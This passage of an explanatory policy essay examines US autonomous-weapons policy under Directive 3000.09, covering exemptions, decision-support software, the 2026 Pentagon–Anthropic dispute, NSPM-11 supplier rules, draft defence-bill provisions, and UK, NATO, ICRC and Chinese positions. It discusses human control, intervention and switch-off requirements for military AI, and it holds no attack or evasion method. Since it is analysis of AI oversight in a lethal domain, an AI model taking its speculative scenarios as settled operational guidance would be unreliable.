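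The loitering weapon that hunts for military trucks along two roads would need both reviews. The battery would probably need neither, because it defends an occupied airbase against missiles and its commander can veto a launch. The exemption therefore covers the setting most dangerous to returning pilots. It is defensible, since such defences have been in use for decades and a base may need one urgently. But Patriot had also been in use for a long time by 2003, and the danger arose because friendly jets were flying among the intended targets.

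An exempt weapon must still meet the judgment standard and the testing rules, and officials are supposed to document why it is exempt. When military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver clause does not cover the judgment standard or the testing section.

### Software that is not a weapon

The directive applies only to weapon systems, and it excludes unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities. It therefore does not cover most decision support systems, including software that drafts plans, schedules aircraft, ranks intelligence reports or recommends targets to a headquarters.

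This puts the boundary in an odd place. The battery's labelling software is part of a weapon system, so the directive covers it. If a headquarters used the same program to recommend targets for next week's air strikes, the directive would probably not apply, although its mistakes could kill more people. The law of war and the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI would still apply. The principles call for appropriate judgment and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but they do not require the directive's senior review.

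CSIS published *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, after President Donald Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026. The paper argues that officials still look for autonomy in the drone or missile, while the important decisions are moving into the software that directs many of them. It proposes defining an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or commands one. This would cover the chain described earlier, in which a satellite, a drone and an artillery unit complete an attack with no human involved, even if no single part counts as an autonomous weapon.

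The new definition would not cover the software that worries most critics of decision support. A person approves the targets that Maven and Lavender produce, so neither system selects and engages targets by itself. Even if an officer spends only 20 seconds approving each name, that approval would keep the software outside the definition. Bondar and Mande also suggest covering any agent whose actions can lead to death or destruction. Read literally, that would require the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs to approve a program that schedules ammunition deliveries, which is hardly necessary.

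Just Security identifies a different weakness, in the phrase "specific target group". An operator may select a particular formation of tanks and leave a semi-autonomous weapon to strike its members, but may not simply select a type of tank. Suppose a brigade sends a drone swarm after a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes ago, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones search the area for individual tanks that might have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group a person selected. This matters because a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the senior review. A time limit on the operator's selection would help, but a formation could still scatter before the limit expires.

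The category also depends on how a force uses a weapon. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack, which would make the drone semi-autonomous in practice. Under the directive, a commander needs specific approval before letting such a drone attack without an operator's decision, unless that new use is also exempt. This safeguard is only a rule, and a commander could be tempted to break it when in a hurry or when an enemy jams the link to the drone.

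### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and the White House began to loosen restrictions on military AI, while some members of Congress tried to pass new ones. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy on 9 January requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions. It labelled the company a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*.

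Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, but acknowledged that such weapons might eventually matter for national defence. The Pentagon held that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on military use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that it wanted to use AI in weapons that operate without human involvement.

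On those statements, the two sides disagreed less about any particular weapon than about who should decide. "Any lawful use" is broad, because Directive 3000.09 permits fully autonomous weapons that pass review. The Pentagon has a strong case that a force cannot rely on software its supplier might withdraw during a war. If the battery's labels vanished during a raid, the crew would have to identify ten tracks by hand in 100 seconds. A company also answers to its owners and customers, not to voters. But unlike a sudden withdrawal, a restriction that both sides know about before the purchase lets the force plan around it or buy something else. And Amodei's argument was about reliability, and finding a use lawful does not show that the software is reliable enough for it.

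### New doctrine and a presidential order

The Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April, and Bloomberg reported on it in June. Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a Russian news item based on Bloomberg's report, describes a more important future role for AI in targeting. Its headline makes the stronger claim that the Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets. A larger role could equally mean sorting sensor reports for a human analyst, so the news item is weak evidence of any transfer of authority to AI.

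Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. It also adopted the Pentagon's position on suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although an agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year.

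The supplier rule would protect the battery from losing its labels in a raid, but it could also delay a fix. A supplier who discovered that the latest version mislabels damaged jets would need the government's approval before withdrawing that version, and crews would keep using it in the meantime.

The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor how a system works and its results, and can take corrective action when necessary. The definition sets no deadline, so a commander who switches off the software after learning that the battery has hit a jet has still monitored an outcome and taken corrective action, though this may protect only other pilots.

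The 90 days ended on 3 September. No revised directive is publicly known, and the Pentagon's website still carries the 2023 text, though officials may have finished a revision without publishing it.

Senator Ruben Gallego had objected to the timetable within a week of the order. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, he warned that weaker safeguards or hurried reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). An ally might then withdraw permission for US forces to use its bases or airspace. An enemy who understood this could trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident. Two of the letter's six questions concern decision support systems as well as weapons, so the Pentagon would have to go beyond what the directive covers to answer them.

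Gallego was criticising a revision that nobody had written yet, so the letter is evidence of risks to avoid, not of a flaw in the new rules. A short deadline does not have to produce a weak directive, but it leaves less time to find out whether a shorter test would miss faults that a longer one exposes.

### The Senate's proposal

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The draft would turn the directive's judgment standard and review process into law. According to Liang, it would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. Systems would have to give operators adequate data and keep records of how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

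Collecting near misses would be especially useful because nobody has published a count of the wrong labels that Patriot crews rejected. The committee also wants the Pentagon to study whether AI erodes essential military skills, which laboratory experiments suggest it can.

The supervision requirement is harder to apply. Nobody is supervising a drone that continues its attack after jamming cuts its radio link. Requiring supervision throughout an attack would rule out such drones, which seems unlikely in a bill that also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. But if a means of intervention that worked at launch were enough, the requirement would be weakest under jamming, when forces most want autonomy.

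The draft would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, a use that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to prohibit. A president could therefore make the final decision from options that software had shaped. The office that would check whether autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

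*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Senator Mark Kelly's language on human responsibility as a way to keep humans in charge of lethal force. But responsibility alone does not keep them in charge, because a commander can be responsible for a launch that nobody could have stopped in time.

The version from the House of Representatives committee told the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when updating its directive but left more of the detail to the department. Williams (2026) reports in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* that the full House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to put strong safeguards in the final version.

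Negotiators reached a compromise in December, which The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reported on the 9th. The compromise text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes sections on autonomy requirements for uncrewed boats and on standards for autonomous defences against small drones. The Senate committee's wider framework will bind the Pentagon only if its provisions are in the version that Congress passes and the president signs.

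The Pentagon is reorganising its forces around these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The officials in charge wrote that the defense secretary could delegate existing authority if Congress did not legislate.

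### Britain, NATO, the Red Cross and China

British policy also makes the human role depend on context. The UK rulebook on military AI, Joint Service Publication 936 of November 2024, calls for "appropriate human oversight". The Cove compares this with the wider British policy, which promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". British policy therefore uses the word "control", which US policy avoids, but qualifies it much as US policy qualifies "judgment".

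NATO adopted principles for military AI in 2021 and revised them in 2024. One of them calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. This wording covers all military AI, from programs that recommend targets to missiles that choose them. A NATO report of January 2026 discussed meaningful human control, but the principle does not use that phrase. The principles leave the details to member states, which could cause difficulty if an American battery and a British one defend the same airbase under different instructions about when software may fire.

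The ICRC is a humanitarian organisation and cannot bind any government, but its 2021 position is much more concrete. It wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that target human beings, as well as those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It wants other autonomous weapons to be used only where there are no civilians, with limits on their targets and on the area, duration and scale of their use. People would also have to supervise them and be able to intervene in time. The battery's missile defence could satisfy most of these requirements in a closed military zone. The treaty would prohibit an autonomous drone that attacks infantry, however well it distinguished soldiers from civilians, because it targets human beings.

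China's 2022 working paper for the UN's group of experts would prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it describes by five features: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Acceptable weapons stay under human control, and people can suspend them at any time. A missile that picks its own target and cannot be recalled, but does not learn, fits neither description. Few states would want a weapon with all five features, so banning only those would barely constrain China. The requirement that people can suspend a weapon at any time is much stricter, if China means it literally.

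| Rule or position | What it requires | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| US directive | Appropriate human judgment, realistic testing, and senior review of autonomous weapons that are not exempt | How much judgment is appropriate and how much failure is acceptable |
| US Senate committee's draft | The same, plus supervision, a means of intervention, records and incident reports | How quickly a person must be able to intervene, and what happens when the link fails |
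| UK policy | Appropriate oversight and human involvement suited to the context | Which contexts call for approval, a veto or only limits set beforehand |
| NATO principles | Appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility | Who is responsible in a multinational force, and whether a person must approve attacks |
| ICRC position | No unpredictable or anti-personnel autonomous weapons; limits and timely supervision for others | How much predictability is enough and how quick is "timely" |
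| Chinese position | No weapons with the five unacceptable features; human control of acceptable ones | The status of weapons that fall between the two descriptions |

### Judgment or control

Governments have disagreed for years over whether to require human "judgment" or "control". Forty-two states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement to the UN's experts in September 2025, according to The Cove. Australia did not join them, and its position is closer to that of the United States and Britain.

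A commander who allows ten minutes of automatic fire while every friendly jet is on the ground has exercised judgment, but may be unable to stop the software when a diverted jet appears. The word "control" highlights that problem, but it is also incomplete, because a commander who has a working veto but never examines a track has a kind of control without exercising judgment. Under the philosophical account of meaningful human control, a working veto is not enough, but a treaty that used the phrase without explaining it could still let governments provide nothing more.

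Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing common rules on autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat (2026) reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. UN talks on the subject began in 2013, and the UN had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Experts now have two years to draft a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

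The United States and China may have reached a narrower understanding that month, when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Without a text, neither side can hold the other to particular terms. "Involved" could mean that a human approves every strike, or that a human chooses a setting on the battery hours before the raid.

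### For and against a flexible standard

A fixed rule that a person must approve every launch would be simple, but it could lead to more deaths. In the earlier calculation, with invented error rates, requiring approval let about 14 more missiles through during a raid, but it was the better choice on a quiet night if both kinds of error counted equally. The word "appropriate" can cover the different rules that the same crew with the same software would need on different nights, as well as the separate rule needed for a submarine crossing the deep ocean without a radio link.

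CSIS adds that delay has drawbacks too, because Russia is learning from each use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine while the United States deliberates. That is a good reason to experiment in exercises, as CSIS recommends, but a weaker reason to relax the conditions for fielding a weapon, since a force can also learn quickly from its opponent's mistakes.

Outsiders cannot tell whether a weapon meets the "appropriate" standard. When DefenseScoop (2023), a defence news outlet, asked the Pentagon whether it had assessed any autonomous weapons under the directive, officials would not discuss it. In June 2026 DefenseScoop still described the department as largely unforthcoming. Just Security infers from the directive that the United States does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons. The text does not establish this, because it allows such weapons after review and the results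 of reviews are not public.

The Pentagon also writes the standard, applies that standard to weapons it wants, and can waive the senior review or rewrite the directive. Secrecy is partly justified, because an enemy who knew that the battery needed approval after two automatic launches would send two decoys first. But members of Congress with security clearances could check the reviews without publishing them.

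Replacing the standard with a rigid rule would make compliance easier to check without guaranteeing judgment. An inspector can confirm that the commander pressed the button before every launch, but not that the commander thought about it. The "if-then" rules that Amoroso and Tamburrini propose would keep the flexibility and still be checkable. For the battery, a reviewer could approve automatic fire only against ballistic missiles, or only while no friendly aircraft is within 50 kilometres, and require the commander's approval for every other launch. After an accident, investigators could compare the log with those conditions. Somebody would still have to decide what the battery should do in a situation the reviewer did not anticipate, such as the arrival of a damaged jet with no transponder signal or radio contact.
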